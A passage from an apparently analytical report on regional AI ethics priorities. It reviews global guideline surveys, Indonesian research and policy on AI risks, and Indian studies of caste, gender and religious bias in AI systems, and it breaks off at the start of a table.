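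The chains do give some evidence of separation. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. Two safety researchers could do so 23.6 per cent of the time, and two ethics researchers 15.0 per cent. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short connection to someone in safety than to another ethics researcher. Ethics seems to consist of many small groups that seldom work together. The network contains no information on whether any of these divisions follow national borders.

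The division between AI ethics and AI safety complicates comparisons between regions. Indonesian articles on bias and privacy differ from frontier laboratories' reports in field as well as region, and American ethics researchers would differ from those laboratories in many of the same ways. Isolating the effect of region would require comparing Indonesian ethics papers with American ones, and doing the same for safety papers if Indonesia has enough of them.

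## What do surveys of AI ethics guidelines show about regional priorities?

Early surveys of AI ethics guidelines included almost no documents from Africa or Latin America, so they were barely better than counts of research papers at showing what poorer countries care about. Paper counts favour countries with many researchers. Surveys of guidelines might reduce this bias, because a government can publish AI principles without many researchers.

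### The surveys of 2019 to 2023

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), researchers at ETH Zurich, collected 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18, and 88 per cent dated from after 2016. The researchers grouped the values under eleven headings, five of which appeared in more than half of the documents. The table lists those five first and omits four of the less common ones.

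| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the words counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, inclusion, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
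| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and institutions often used the same word for different demands. Some used "transparency" to mean that developers should publish source code, while others meant that developers should disclose their use of AI.

The United States issued 20 of the documents, the European Union and its member states 19, and the United Kingdom 14. India and the United Arab Emirates issued one each. No African or South American country issued any, so these continents were represented only through international bodies such as UNESCO. The "international" category overstates even this representation, because it includes a statement by G7 leaders and another by European and North American radiologists.

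This is partly because few governments in either region had written anything on AI by early 2019. The search probably also missed some documents. Every title on the list is in English, French or Italian, and the list omits Mauritius's 2018 AI strategy, although it includes a discussion paper for India's national strategy.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a later survey led from a Catholic university in southern Brazil, was more than twice as large. The team collected 200 documents from 37 countries by merging two public inventories and searching the web for more. They accepted texts in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Each team member coded a share, and one person then reviewed all 200. This made the coding more consistent, but they report no measure of how often two coders agreed.

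The United States issued 58 of the documents, Canada 11 and Western Europe 63, together 66 per cent of the total. Latin America issued seven, three of them Brazilian, while Africa and India issued one each. The team could read Spanish and Portuguese, so language can hardly explain the low Latin American count. For other regions, Corrêa and colleagues attribute the low counts to the few languages they could read, the lack of good inventories and their unfamiliarity with where to look. They add that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data-protection laws, which fall outside such a survey.

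Corrêa and colleagues sorted the guidelines' contents into 17 principles. The five most common were transparency, reliability and safety (78 per cent of documents), fairness, privacy (about 69 per cent) and accountability. Labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness were among the least common. The top five were the same in North America and Europe. In Asia, beneficence, here meaning both doing good and avoiding harm, ranked fifth at 74 per cent, and accountability ranked sixth at 70 per cent. Most of the Asian documents came from East Asia, so this small difference is weak evidence about priorities in the Global South.

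A similar ranking for Latin America would be close to meaningless because it would rest on only seven documents. If one more or one fewer of them mentioned a principle, that principle's share would change by 14 percentage points. Even if the seven were a random sample, a principle that appeared in four of them could have a true share between about 18 and 90 per cent.

A region's ranking of principles also depends partly on which types of institution wrote its guidelines. Worldwide, governments mentioned transparency most often, companies reliability, and civil society groups fairness. Companies issued 35 per cent of the North American documents and governments 17 per cent, but their shares of the whole collection were equal.

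Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents were concerned mainly with long-term risks such as superintelligent AI. Others may also have considered such risks, since Corrêa and colleagues put 52 per cent in a mixed category for documents with both short-term and longer-term concerns. The longer-term concerns could be human extinction, lost jobs or environmental damage. Corrêa and colleagues found the low attention to safety "alarming", so researchers in Brazil don't all regard frontier risks as a distraction.

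In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022), working in Montreal, compared 100 sets of principles from 29 countries by continent. They used Excel search patterns to find strings such as "safe" and "fair". Europe had 210 matches, North America 201, Asia 103, Oceania 23, South America 14 and Africa 6. They concluded that eleven principles, including transparency, privacy and fairness, appear across most continents.

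All six African matches come from one document, which the think tank Research ICT Africa wrote to recommend ways of including sub-Saharan Africa in global AI ethics. Tidjon and Khomh treat it as South Africa's national principles, although no government issued it. The document recommends introducing "safeguards", which probably explains why safety appears among South Africa's priorities, since the search pattern accepted any word containing "safe". Another recommendation concerns collective as well as individual privacy rights, but they count it simply as privacy. The document also recommends defining African values for AI and aligning AI frameworks with them. None of the 33 keywords matches this, so the comparison omits the most distinctively African recommendation.

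### Four concerns and ten policies

*AI Ethics for the Global South* (Vijayakumar, 2024) gives the gap in such surveys as a reason to begin with scholarship instead of guidelines. The discussion paper, from RIS, a New Delhi think tank attached to India's foreign ministry, sorts scholarship on AI and the Global South into four concerns.

Extractivism is the fear that AI continues the colonial pattern of taking resources from poor countries to enrich others. The resources include personal data, which is why some scholars speak of data colonialism, as well as minerals and the badly paid labour of people who train algorithms. The countries that supply these things also bear much of the environmental damage. (Vijayakumar's example is rare-earth mining in Congo, but Congo is known for cobalt, and China mines most of the world's rare earths.)

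Ethnocentrism means treating one culture's ethics as the standard for everyone. Vijayakumar writes that American and European institutions base AI ethics mostly on Immanuel Kant's duty-centred philosophy, and lists alternatives that scholars have proposed. These include Buddhist ethics, Islamic ethics and the African idea of Ubuntu, which holds that people become who they are through others. The claim about Kant is doubtful as a description of AI ethics guidelines, since principles such as beneficence and non-maleficence came from medicine and many others come from human rights law.

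Exclusion covers several ways AI could leave people worse off. Companies may automate call centres and other work they now outsource to poorer countries. Countries without reliable electricity or enough trained engineers may gain little in return. Biased systems may also shut people out of services, and those people rarely have any part in discussions of AI ethics.

The last concern is that voluntary principles can't be enforced, so companies can look responsible without anyone being able to hold them to account. Some Southern writers also worry about stricter global rules. Vijayakumar warns of "technology denial regimes", export controls that keep advanced technology from rising powers, and wants any regulation to leave poorer countries room to develop their own AI.

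Vijayakumar doesn't say how many works the four concerns are drawn from or how those works were found, so the concerns are one reader's synthesis and don't show how common each one is. Some of the sources are also European. For example, the section on ethnocentrism cites Jobin and colleagues in Zurich.

The second half of Vijayakumar's paper reviews national AI policies. The abstract lists nine countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mauritius, Qatar and Thailand), and the body adds Egypt. Vijayakumar found five themes that recur across the policies: inclusivity, sustainable development, human rights, privacy and security, and accountability. All the countries except Qatar and Indonesia use the phrase "responsible AI", whereas the European Union prefers "trustworthy" and American officials prefer "safe and secure".

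The governments interpret these themes differently. India and Indonesia connect people's well-being to their constitutions, while Malaysia refers more vaguely to human benefit and happiness. Chile wants AI plans suited to each of its climate zones. Chile and Argentina emphasise workers' rights, which Vijayakumar tentatively attributes to the strength of Latin American socialism. Thailand includes autonomous weapons in its discussion of security.

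Vijayakumar concludes that the Global South should support a development-centred model of AI governance led by India. The review gives some support for the focus on development, since nearly all these governments see AI as a route to growth, but it offers no evidence that the other nine want India to speak for them.

### The newest surveys

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for AI strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They coded 74 of these strategies, along with the regional strategies of the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries, recording each strategy's goals, means of reaching them and principles.

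Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. The strategies differ much more on human rights goals, public participation in governing AI, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin call this kind of pattern "divergence within convergence" and warn that governments may be adopting ethical language without following through. Of the three regional strategies, the African Union's most closely matches those of its member states.

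The Global Index on Responsible AI also measures whether governments act on what they publish. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index and released the second edition in July 2026. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives the main results. The center hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence of laws, policies and their implementation between November 2023 and September 2025. Using local experts should have reduced the language problem that earlier surveyors faced.

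Countries in the Global North scored 55 out of 100 on average, and those in the Global South scored 27. Africa had the lowest regional average, 22. But individual countries' scores varied a lot. Brazil (63) and Chile (62) scored higher than the United States (53), and Nigeria (46) scored higher than China (44).

Since the index's first edition in 2024, the average number of its topics that a country's frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The North added more topics, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The press release presents the results as rapid Southern growth, which is accurate in percentage terms, since the Southern average rose by 88 per cent and the Northern average by 35 per cent.

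The center built its indicators from the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A government that copies those texts into national policy will therefore tend to score well on the policy indicators, and one that pursues a priority found in neither text will get no credit for it. The index measures how far countries have carried out an international agenda, but it can't show whether they would have chosen it themselves.

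### Where scholars and governments part

The index nonetheless has indicators relevant to each of Vijayakumar's four concerns. The table lists them alongside scholars' fears and the ten governments' policies.

| Concern | What scholars fear | What the ten governments wrote | The index in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractivism | Foreign firms take data, minerals and cheap labour | AI will speed up development; a few mention the environment or workers' rights | 29% of countries have frameworks on labour protection, 27% on AI's environmental effects |
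| Ethnocentrism | One culture's ethics passes for universal | India and Indonesia cite their constitutions; Chile cites cultural diversity | 35% have frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Exclusion | Automation and bias leave poor people worse off | AI can bring services to people who lack them | 53% have frameworks on retraining workers |
| Enforcement | Voluntary principles leave companies unaccountable | Accountability is a principle, but the laws to back it are often still under discussion | 78% of Southern framework cases are non-binding, against 42% in the North |

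Scholars' and governments' concerns overlap most on exclusion, although they mean different things by it. Many of the scholars worry that AI will harm marginalised people, while the governments worry more that these people will miss out on AI. Egypt's strategy, for instance, presents AI as an opportunity to bring marginalised people into safety-net programmes, and Malaysia's equates inclusiveness partly with closing the digital divide. A critic of biased welfare algorithms might object that Egypt's plan could itself exclude people.

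Scholars and governments are furthest apart on extractivism. The scholarship that Vijayakumar cites often describes AI as an extension of colonial power, whereas the policy of Mauritius describes it as "a new pillar" of growth. The two views are compatible in principle, since a country can want AI and also want better terms for its data and labour. But a minister trying to attract a foreign data centre has a reason to leave colonialism out of the national strategy. Governments are also more interested in retraining workers than in protecting them, which fits the same pattern.

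Both groups say relatively little about harm that Southern governments do with AI. Scholars who write about extraction mainly accuse foreign companies and the states that back them, and governments seldom criticize their own use of AI. Brazil's policy is a partial exception because it calls for supervision to prevent the misuse of facial recognition in public security. The index found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and only 18 per cent of countries require officials to disclose the algorithmic systems they use.

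These comparisons are rough because the scholars don't necessarily come from the ten countries, and most of the policies date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots became popular.

### Shared values or copied texts?

Governments may agree on principles because they hold similar values, or because their officials copied the same international documents. The most likely sources are the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), 42 countries signed the OECD principles on 22 May 2019. UNESCO's member states, which include almost every country in the Global South, adopted the recommendation in November 2021.

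The OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation cannot explain the agreement that Jobin and colleagues found, because the OECD principles are not on their list and UNESCO's recommendation did not yet exist. American and European institutions had already settled on much the same principles, and the OECD's drafters probably drew on those. Most Southern governments wrote their AI policies later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that national strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, so the officials writing them could consult both the OECD and UNESCO texts.

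Some guidelines copy from others. The five principles of the Global Partnership on AI, an association of governments and experts, have the same headings as the OECD's, in the same order. The G20, whose members include Argentina, Brazil, India and Indonesia, also took its principles from the OECD. Vijayakumar reports that six of the ten national policies (those of Brazil, Chile, Egypt, India, Indonesia and Thailand) refer to the OECD and UNESCO principles, and that Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia borrowed from the European Union and Singapore.

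The details of this evidence are unreliable. Vijayakumar cites the Thai document as from 2018, earlier than both texts, and the Egyptian one as from 2019, earlier than UNESCO's, so some of the dates or references must be wrong. The paper also says that all ten countries signed both texts, which seems untrue of the OECD's. India and Malaysia, for example, had not formally adopted it.

Faveri and Bhasin's results are evidence against the idea that officials simply copied the two international texts. Human rights and inclusion are prominent in both texts, but they are among the subjects on which national strategies differ most. Officials seem to have borrowed a common list of subjects and then chosen which to develop, so their choices are better evidence of national priorities than the list is.

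A government may also borrow a text because it agrees with it. Southern governments took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendation, so a minister who repeats it may be repeating text the country helped negotiate. Still, a vote at UNESCO is weak evidence that a government agrees with the text. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that the spread of AI often deepens inequalities of power between the West and the Global Majority. A government that has few specialists and needs foreign investment has good reasons to sign whatever its partners have signed.

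The index found evidence of implementation for only 45 per cent of active frameworks in Southern countries, compared with 55 per cent worldwide. The gap could mean that some governments copied values they don't really hold, but it could also come from a lack of means. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argue that supposedly universal principles presuppose resources and influence that are common only in richer countries. For example, people in the Global South who complain about an algorithm often reach a company's regional office, whose staff deal with sales and have no authority over the product. Even a government that believes in accountability may be unable to secure it for them.

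Counting the word "fairness" cannot settle the matter, because both explanations predict that the word will be common. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments with shared values would mention fairness, and 95 per cent of governments that copied. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and then found the word in a policy, should raise the probability of copying from 50 to only 51 per cent. An unusual phrase is far more informative. If 60 per cent of copiers would reproduce the OECD's heading "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" word for word, but only 3 per cent of independent authors would happen to write it, finding it should raise the probability of copying to 95 per cent. (All these percentages are invented.)

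The count also doesn't show what governments mean by a principle. Jobin and colleagues put equality, access and the right to redress under "justice and fairness", so three governments that each demanded a different one of these would all be counted under the same principle. Corrêa and colleagues point out that, in their own collection of guidelines, the Internet Society defines fairness as AI that creates opportunities for everyone, while a New Zealand industry group defines it as AI that does no unjust harm. A country that kept AI out of public services altogether could meet the second definition but would fail the first.

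A better test would compare each policy's wording with that of earlier texts and examine how policies changed after 2019 and 2021. Faveri and Bhasin similarly note that an analyst who ignores timing can mistake independent responses to the same problem for imitation. Researchers could also look for passages with no counterpart in the international texts, such as Chile's plans for its climatic zones. These passages are the most likely to reflect local priorities, but a coder using a fixed list of principles has no category for them.

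## Which AI risks does Indonesian research emphasise?

Research on AI in Indonesia deals mostly with personal data and gaps in the law, and contains almost nothing on alignment or catastrophic risk. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few studies with small samples, mostly in minor journals or conference proceedings. The only large sample covers literature worldwide, not just Indonesia's.

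### Indonesian maps of the world's literature

Indonesian authors have made bibliometric maps of AI ethics, but the papers on them come from everywhere, as with the map that Qiu and colleagues made in China. Gunadi and Robandi (2025), in *Mapping the intersection of ethics, AI, and higher education*, searched Scopus for records that combined a word for ethics, a term for AI, and "university", "college" or "higher education". They found 518 and kept 484 after removing duplicates and incomplete records. (They write that the search ran to 2023, but they also report 118 papers for 2024.)

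The rankings cover publishers and institutions but not countries. University College London and Oxford lead the institutions with 10 papers each, followed by King's College London with eight. The University of South Africa, with six, is the only African institution in the top ten, and none of the ten is in Southeast Asia.

The keywords form two main clusters. One is about education and includes "students", "curricula", "academic integrity" and "data privacy". The other is medical and includes "major clinical study", "female" and "middle-aged", which are standard labels that indexers attach to clinical papers. The search probably caught these papers because their abstracts mention university hospitals. Scopus classes 129 of the 484 papers as medicine, so a good part of this map of higher education is about health care. The newest keywords include "ChatGPT" and "generative AI".

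Academic integrity appears on the map because Gunadi and Robandi searched for papers about universities. They report no keyword about disinformation, alignment or catastrophic risk, but their search would have missed most papers on those subjects. The study reflects Indonesian research mainly in its choice of topic, which two members of an education faculty in Indonesia considered worth mapping. Some of its references look unreliable. One is to an article by "J. Doe and R. Roe", the traditional placeholder names for parties to a lawsuit, and another gives the wrong title for the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3.

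Hastuti and Syafruddin (2023), two scholars at an Islamic college in Jakarta, also used VOSviewer in *Ethical Considerations in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that the core themes of AI ethics were big data, social value, algorithms and "ethical aspect", which are general enough to fit almost any collection of papers on the subject. The abstract doesn't specify the database or the number of records, so the themes are hard to compare with those of other studies.

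### Research about Indonesia

In *Digital Ethics in AI-Based Services in Indonesia*, Kunjani, Shah and colleagues (2025) reviewed articles about Indonesia. The seven researchers, from a business department in Surabaya, started with 100 items from databases they did not name. They removed 82 that were books, theses, websites or other types they did not accept, then four whose content did not qualify, and six that did not fit their focus on private companies. That left eight articles, published between 2020 and 2024.

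Most of the eight papers are legal or policy analyses. In 2020, for example, Utomo found that peer-to-peer lenders' automated systems gave them unrestricted access to borrowers' personal data, which harmed the borrowers. Others cover customer profiling by financial companies, AI in legal services, and government cybersecurity. Kunjani and colleagues conclude that Indonesia's main problems are weak and scattered rules, poor public understanding of digital privacy, and the lack of a single supervisory body.

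The emphasis on privacy partly reflects the choice to review work on AI and data protection. But Indonesians also have practical reasons to worry about privacy. The national cyber agency recorded 103 suspected data breaches in 2023. In a 2021 survey by Gadjah Mada University, 98.9 per cent of respondents said they knew what personal data was, but only 18.4 per cent could correctly identify all the types.

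The review has other weaknesses. Two of the eight articles are credited to different authors in its text and in its table. Kunjani and colleagues also say they excluded other articles for not being mainly about private companies, but the same is true of at least two of the eight they included, one on courts and one on government cybersecurity.

In public administration research, Nugroho (2025) names algorithmic discrimination, privacy violations, mass surveillance and the use of AI for political ends as risks. For *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Political Ethics*, Nugroho analysed ten Indonesian policy documents, the European Union's AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation, and interviewed five officials, academics and observers. Nugroho found that Indonesia had no law specific to AI and no agency to oversee its ethics. An interviewee from the communications ministry said that each sector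 was "moving independently".

Nugroho also scores countries' regulatory readiness out of 100, giving Indonesia 45, Malaysia 60 and Singapore 85. The paper doesn't explain how the evidence supports these particular scores. It also refers to Indonesia's data protection law as a bill, although it passed in 2022. The interviews are more useful than the scores, but there are only five.

The table shows which risks appear in the three studies that give their sample sizes. The middle column is based on Kunjani and colleagues' summaries of the eight articles.

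| Risk | World literature on higher education (484 records) | Articles about Indonesia (8) | Policy study (12 documents, 5 interviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to education or academic integrity | Main subject | None; education appears only as a remedy | Not discussed |
| Misuse or loss of personal data | A keyword | 7 of 8 | Discussed |
| Gaps in law or policy | Not a reported keyword | 8 of 8 | Main subject |
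| Bias or discrimination | "Fairness" is a keyword | 2 or 3 of 8 | Discussed |
| Disinformation | Not a reported keyword | A passing mention of "information manipulation" | Not discussed |
| Job losses | Not a reported keyword | None | Not discussed |
| Misalignment or catastrophe | Not a reported keyword | None | Not discussed |

The zeros in the middle column are weak evidence. If one in ten Indonesian papers on AI discussed catastrophic risk, a random sample of eight would still have a 43 per cent chance of including none that did, and these eight are far from a random sample. Only one has an Indonesian title, so the table contains almost no information about journals in Bahasa Indonesia. Disinformation and cheating by students could be common subjects in those journals without appearing in these studies.

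The article closest to alignment researchers' concerns is a 2021 comparison of German and Indonesian law by Koos, a German legal scholar. Koos discusses AI that acts without human intervention, but his concern is that contract law assumes a person made the decision. Alignment researchers would ask why the system acted as it did and how to prevent such actions.

### Pancasila and Semar

Some Indonesian scholars want to base AI ethics on local ideas. The most obvious candidate is Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state: belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice for all Indonesians. Schools teach the principles, and the constitution's preamble contains them.

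Nugroho derives three duties from Pancasila. Social justice would require audits to check that public algorithms do not disadvantage vulnerable groups. *Gotong royong*, or mutual cooperation, would require the government to consult the people affected when it makes AI policy. (*Gotong royong* is not one of Pancasila's five principles, but Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, said it summed them up.) Belief in God and respect for humanity would together require transparency, so that people could understand decisions about them.

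The duties Nugroho proposes could affect the government's plan to use AI in the president's priority programmes, including a $15 billion scheme for free meals (Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). If officials wanted an algorithm to choose which schools should get meals first, they would have to consult teachers and parents, check whether the algorithm ranked remote schools too low because it had less data on them, and explain its choices.

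However, Nugroho does not specify which groups an audit should compare, how large a difference would be unacceptable or who could stop the system. UNESCO's recommendation would support much the same duties, so it is unclear what Pancasila adds to their content. Pancasila could matter more when two aims conflict. If meals on remote islands cost three times as much, "social justice for all Indonesians" might favour reaching those islands anyway. But an official could use the same principle to argue for feeding as many children as possible.

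Appealing to Pancasila could still help persuade Indonesian officials, who may take a duty more seriously if it comes from their own constitution, though none of these studies tests this. Relying on principles this broad is also dangerous. Suharto, who ruled until 1998, made Pancasila the compulsory basis of all social organisations and used it against his critics, so a government could presumably also invoke it to defend surveillance.

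Muhtar and Asta (2025), in *The Philosophy of Semar as an Ethical Framework*, take three maxims from Semar, a character in *wayang*, the Javanese shadow theatre. Semar is a god in the form of a clownish servant, and he advises the heroes he serves. Muhtar and Asta apply *ojo dumeh*, a warning not to be arrogant just because one has power, to the misuse of technology. They use *eling*, "remember", to ask developers to keep in mind what a system is for and how it affects society and the environment. They use *waspada*, "be vigilant", to call for reducing risks such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and unequal access.

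The lenders in Utomo's article show what the maxims might mean in practice. *Ojo dumeh* would mean not reading a borrower's contact list merely because the app allows it. *Eling* would rule out using data collected for a credit check to shame the borrower later, and *waspada* would mean testing the system for errors before and after its release. Unlike most published principles, *ojo dumeh* addresses the attitude of people who hold power. But the maxims do not specify how much testing is enough or what should happen to a lender who ignores them. Muhtar and Asta acknowledge that somebody still has to develop a framework for applying them.

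Muhtar and Asta's reference list includes two works on catastrophic and existential risk, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, so some Indonesian scholars do encounter this literature. *Waspada* could easily cover such dangers, but the risks they name in their abstract are bias, privacy and access.

### Indonesia's rules and roadmap

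The OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists algorithmic bias, privacy violations, poor data security and misuse of AI as the main risks in Indonesia's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). The white paper, written by the communications ministry, proposes a national task force to monitor progress. Its priorities for using AI include farming, health, education and public administration. Indonesia still has no AI law, but it has an AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, a 2022 data protection law and a 2023 ministerial circular that gives guidance on AI ethics without the force of law.

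The ministry wants to issue the roadmap and a set of ethics rules as presidential regulations. It had sent drafts of both to the State Secretariat by late June 2026, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*. At the end of October, the government was still working on them and relying on existing laws, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

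The roadmap regulation is meant to run only until 2029. Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, argued in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) that a ten-year policy would be too slow to adapt. He added that generative AI had produced consequences even its developers did not expect.

The Jakarta Post argued in its editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) that executive orders and decrees alone are inadequate for such a consequential technology. Putra (2026) reported in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* that a parliamentary commission asked in November for an AI bill to go on the 2027 legislative programme. The commission's deputy chairman complained that Indonesia had fallen behind Malaysia and Singapore. The head of the legislative committee replied that the bill could join the short-term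 list only if its academic draft, a background study, was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list.

Even a law would leave practical work to do. Heru Sutadi, who runs a technology policy institute, says Indonesia has sound principles but lacks the technical standards, audits and skilled people to apply them (Antara News, *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says*, 2026).

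### What the public and officials worry about

The broadest evidence on Indonesians' concerns comes from UNESCO's readiness assessment, a review of how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. UNESCO completed the assessment with the communications ministry and reported that more than 500 people from government, universities, civil society and business took part in five regions "from Aceh to Bali" (UNESCO, 2024). That description suggests the consultations may have missed the far east of the country, including Papua.

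Job losses were a pressing concern in UNESCO's assessment. Participants in rural areas focused on employment, while those in cities stressed responsible use of AI. The assessment also found that few people knew AI could reinforce bias and discrimination, despite Indonesia's many ethnic groups, and that AI research received less funding than in neighbouring countries. UNESCO recommended a national AI agency, ethical rules in line with international standards, and better access to training and infrastructure outside the capital. It released the report in February 2025 after a review, according to The Jakarta Post's *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia* (2025).

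Job losses do not appear in any of the three studies in the table or in the OECD entry's list of the roadmap's risks. One likely reason is that lawyers and policy scholars wrote most of the articles about Indonesia, whereas UNESCO also consulted people in places where work is the main worry. If so, academic papers are a poor guide to what Indonesians in general fear from AI.

Officials have recently used some AI safety vocabulary. Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026) reports that communications minister Meutya Hafid supported building safety into AI from the start. President Prabowo Subianto called for AI to stay under human control at a summit in Manila in November, according to Putra's *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia* (2026). "Human control" can mean a clerk checking an algorithm's decisions or the containment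 of a highly capable system, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of concern about frontier models.

In October, Nezar warned more specifically that AI agents with authority to act for banks could make errors that cause large losses or even chaos across the economy, and that faulty medical systems could endanger patients' lives. Economic chaos might well count as a catastrophe, but Nezar attributed it to mistakes by systems with too much authority and did not suggest that the agents might pursue goals of their own.

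## Which AI risks does Indian research emphasise?

Much of the research on AI in India is about whether systems treat people differently because of caste, religion, gender or region, and whether the data include the poorest people at all. Many of the Indian studies test AI models directly, whereas most of the Indonesian studies were legal or philosophical. Indian engineers also work on deepfakes, privacy and the security of language models, and the government has an institute for AI safety. These studies measure particular harms, not how often Indian papers discuss each one, so they cannot be used to rank the country's concerns.

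Several of the researchers grew up in India but work at American companies or universities, so counting papers by the country of the institution would miss part of this literature.

### Three claims about fairness in India

Later studies of caste bias in AI often cite *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). The five researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 people for an hour each. These included 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law or public policy, all with at least ten years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The researchers also studied news reports and policy documents on Indian systems since 2009, beginning with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.

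"Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond" (2021) argues that data about Indians are often unreliable. At the time, about half the population had no internet access, and most of those people were women, villagers or Adivasis (members of indigenous tribes). In door-to-door surveys, men often answered for the women of the household. Lending apps judged borrowers partly by whether they phoned their parents daily and had more than 58 contacts. A company supplying face recognition to police in eight states tried to reduce its model's bias by retraining it on photographs of film stars, who tend to be fair-skinned and conventionally attractive.

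Sambasivan and colleagues also accuse AI developers of double standards. Their interviewees felt that companies and the state used Indians as test subjects and gave them little chance to complain. In cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, Dalit sanitation workers had to wear trackers with cameras and microphones, and some women avoided toilets for fear of being filmed. Several interviewees said that Indian AI engineers were mostly men from privileged castes who knew little about how other people live.

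Finally, they describe uncritical enthusiasm for AI. In a 2019 international survey, Indians were the most likely to rate AI as "exciting" and "mostly good for society". Officials first wanted Delhi's face recognition system for finding criminals, and later for finding missing children. In January 2020, police used it to help arrest more than a thousand protesters, although it reportedly could not tell boys from girls.

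The interviewees' work makes them good sources on how systems fail, but not on how often they fail or what engineers think. The researchers did not survey engineers' castes. Internet access has also spread a lot since 2021, so fewer people are now missing from the data because they are offline.

### A fairness test that misses the poorest

The argument about data matters most for the usual fairness tests, which compare how a system treats different groups. One such test, equal opportunity, requires that people who deserve a favourable decision have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

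Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a district would repay a loan. A lending app that relies on phone records has data on 900 of the men and 400 of the women, and approves 720 men and 320 women. The approval rate is 80 per cent for both, so the app passes a test that compares these rates. But across the district, it approves 72 per cent of the creditworthy men and only 32 per cent of the creditworthy women. Even if the app approved all 400 women it has data on, the women's figure would rise to only 40 per cent.

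Shared phones can hide a gap between men and women even among the people in the data. Suppose that women actually use 200 of the 900 accounts in men's names. The app approves 595 of the 700 accounts that men use (85 per cent) but only 125 of these 200, perhaps because women who share a phone are poorer. The records show an approval rate of 80 per cent both for accounts in men's names (720 of 900) and for those in women's names (320 of 400). When the accounts are grouped by who uses them, the rate is 85 per cent for men and 74 per cent for women (445 of 600).

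Sambasivan and colleagues heard of a similar case. One interviewee had found that women who expected the scoring to be biased against them took out loans in male relatives' names and then repaid the loans. The repayments presumably improved the men's records. An auditor could find such problems only by looking beyond the app's data, for example with a household survey of who uses each phone.

Nearly all the interviewees also mentioned reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for disadvantaged groups. These quotas can conflict with equal opportunity. If Dalits make up 8 per cent of the qualified applicants for a set of posts, equal opportunity would give them about 8 per cent of the posts, while a 15 per cent quota would give them 15 per cent. An engineer who applied the standard test of equal opportunity could mistake a system that was following Indian law for a biased one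 and change it.

### Measuring caste and religious bias

Caste is a hereditary ranking that traditionally places Brahmins at the top, followed by Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras, with Dalits beneath them all. The government uses different categories: Scheduled Castes (mostly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and "General" for everyone else.

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters with the 2011 census. In stories about births in Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share of characters was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced this bias in some states and overcorrected it in others. Hindus were over-represented in all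 four states, and these requests did not help in three of them.

Seth and colleagues suspect that the model exaggerates whatever is most common in its training data. If 60 per cent of the wedding stories in that data featured upper castes, a model that always wrote the most likely story would feature them every time. More varied data would not fix this unless it changed which group was most common. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could not inspect the training data.

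Other researchers test whether models judge people differently by caste. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) used 200 real profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com. They gave each profile every combination of five castes and five income brackets, which produced 5,000 versions. They asked five models to take the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family", and to rate each match from 1 to 10. The table shows GPT-5-nano's scores for social acceptance, estimated by a regression that adjusts for income, education, profession, age and height.

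| Point of view | Brahmin candidate | Kshatriya | Vaishya | Shudra | Dalit |
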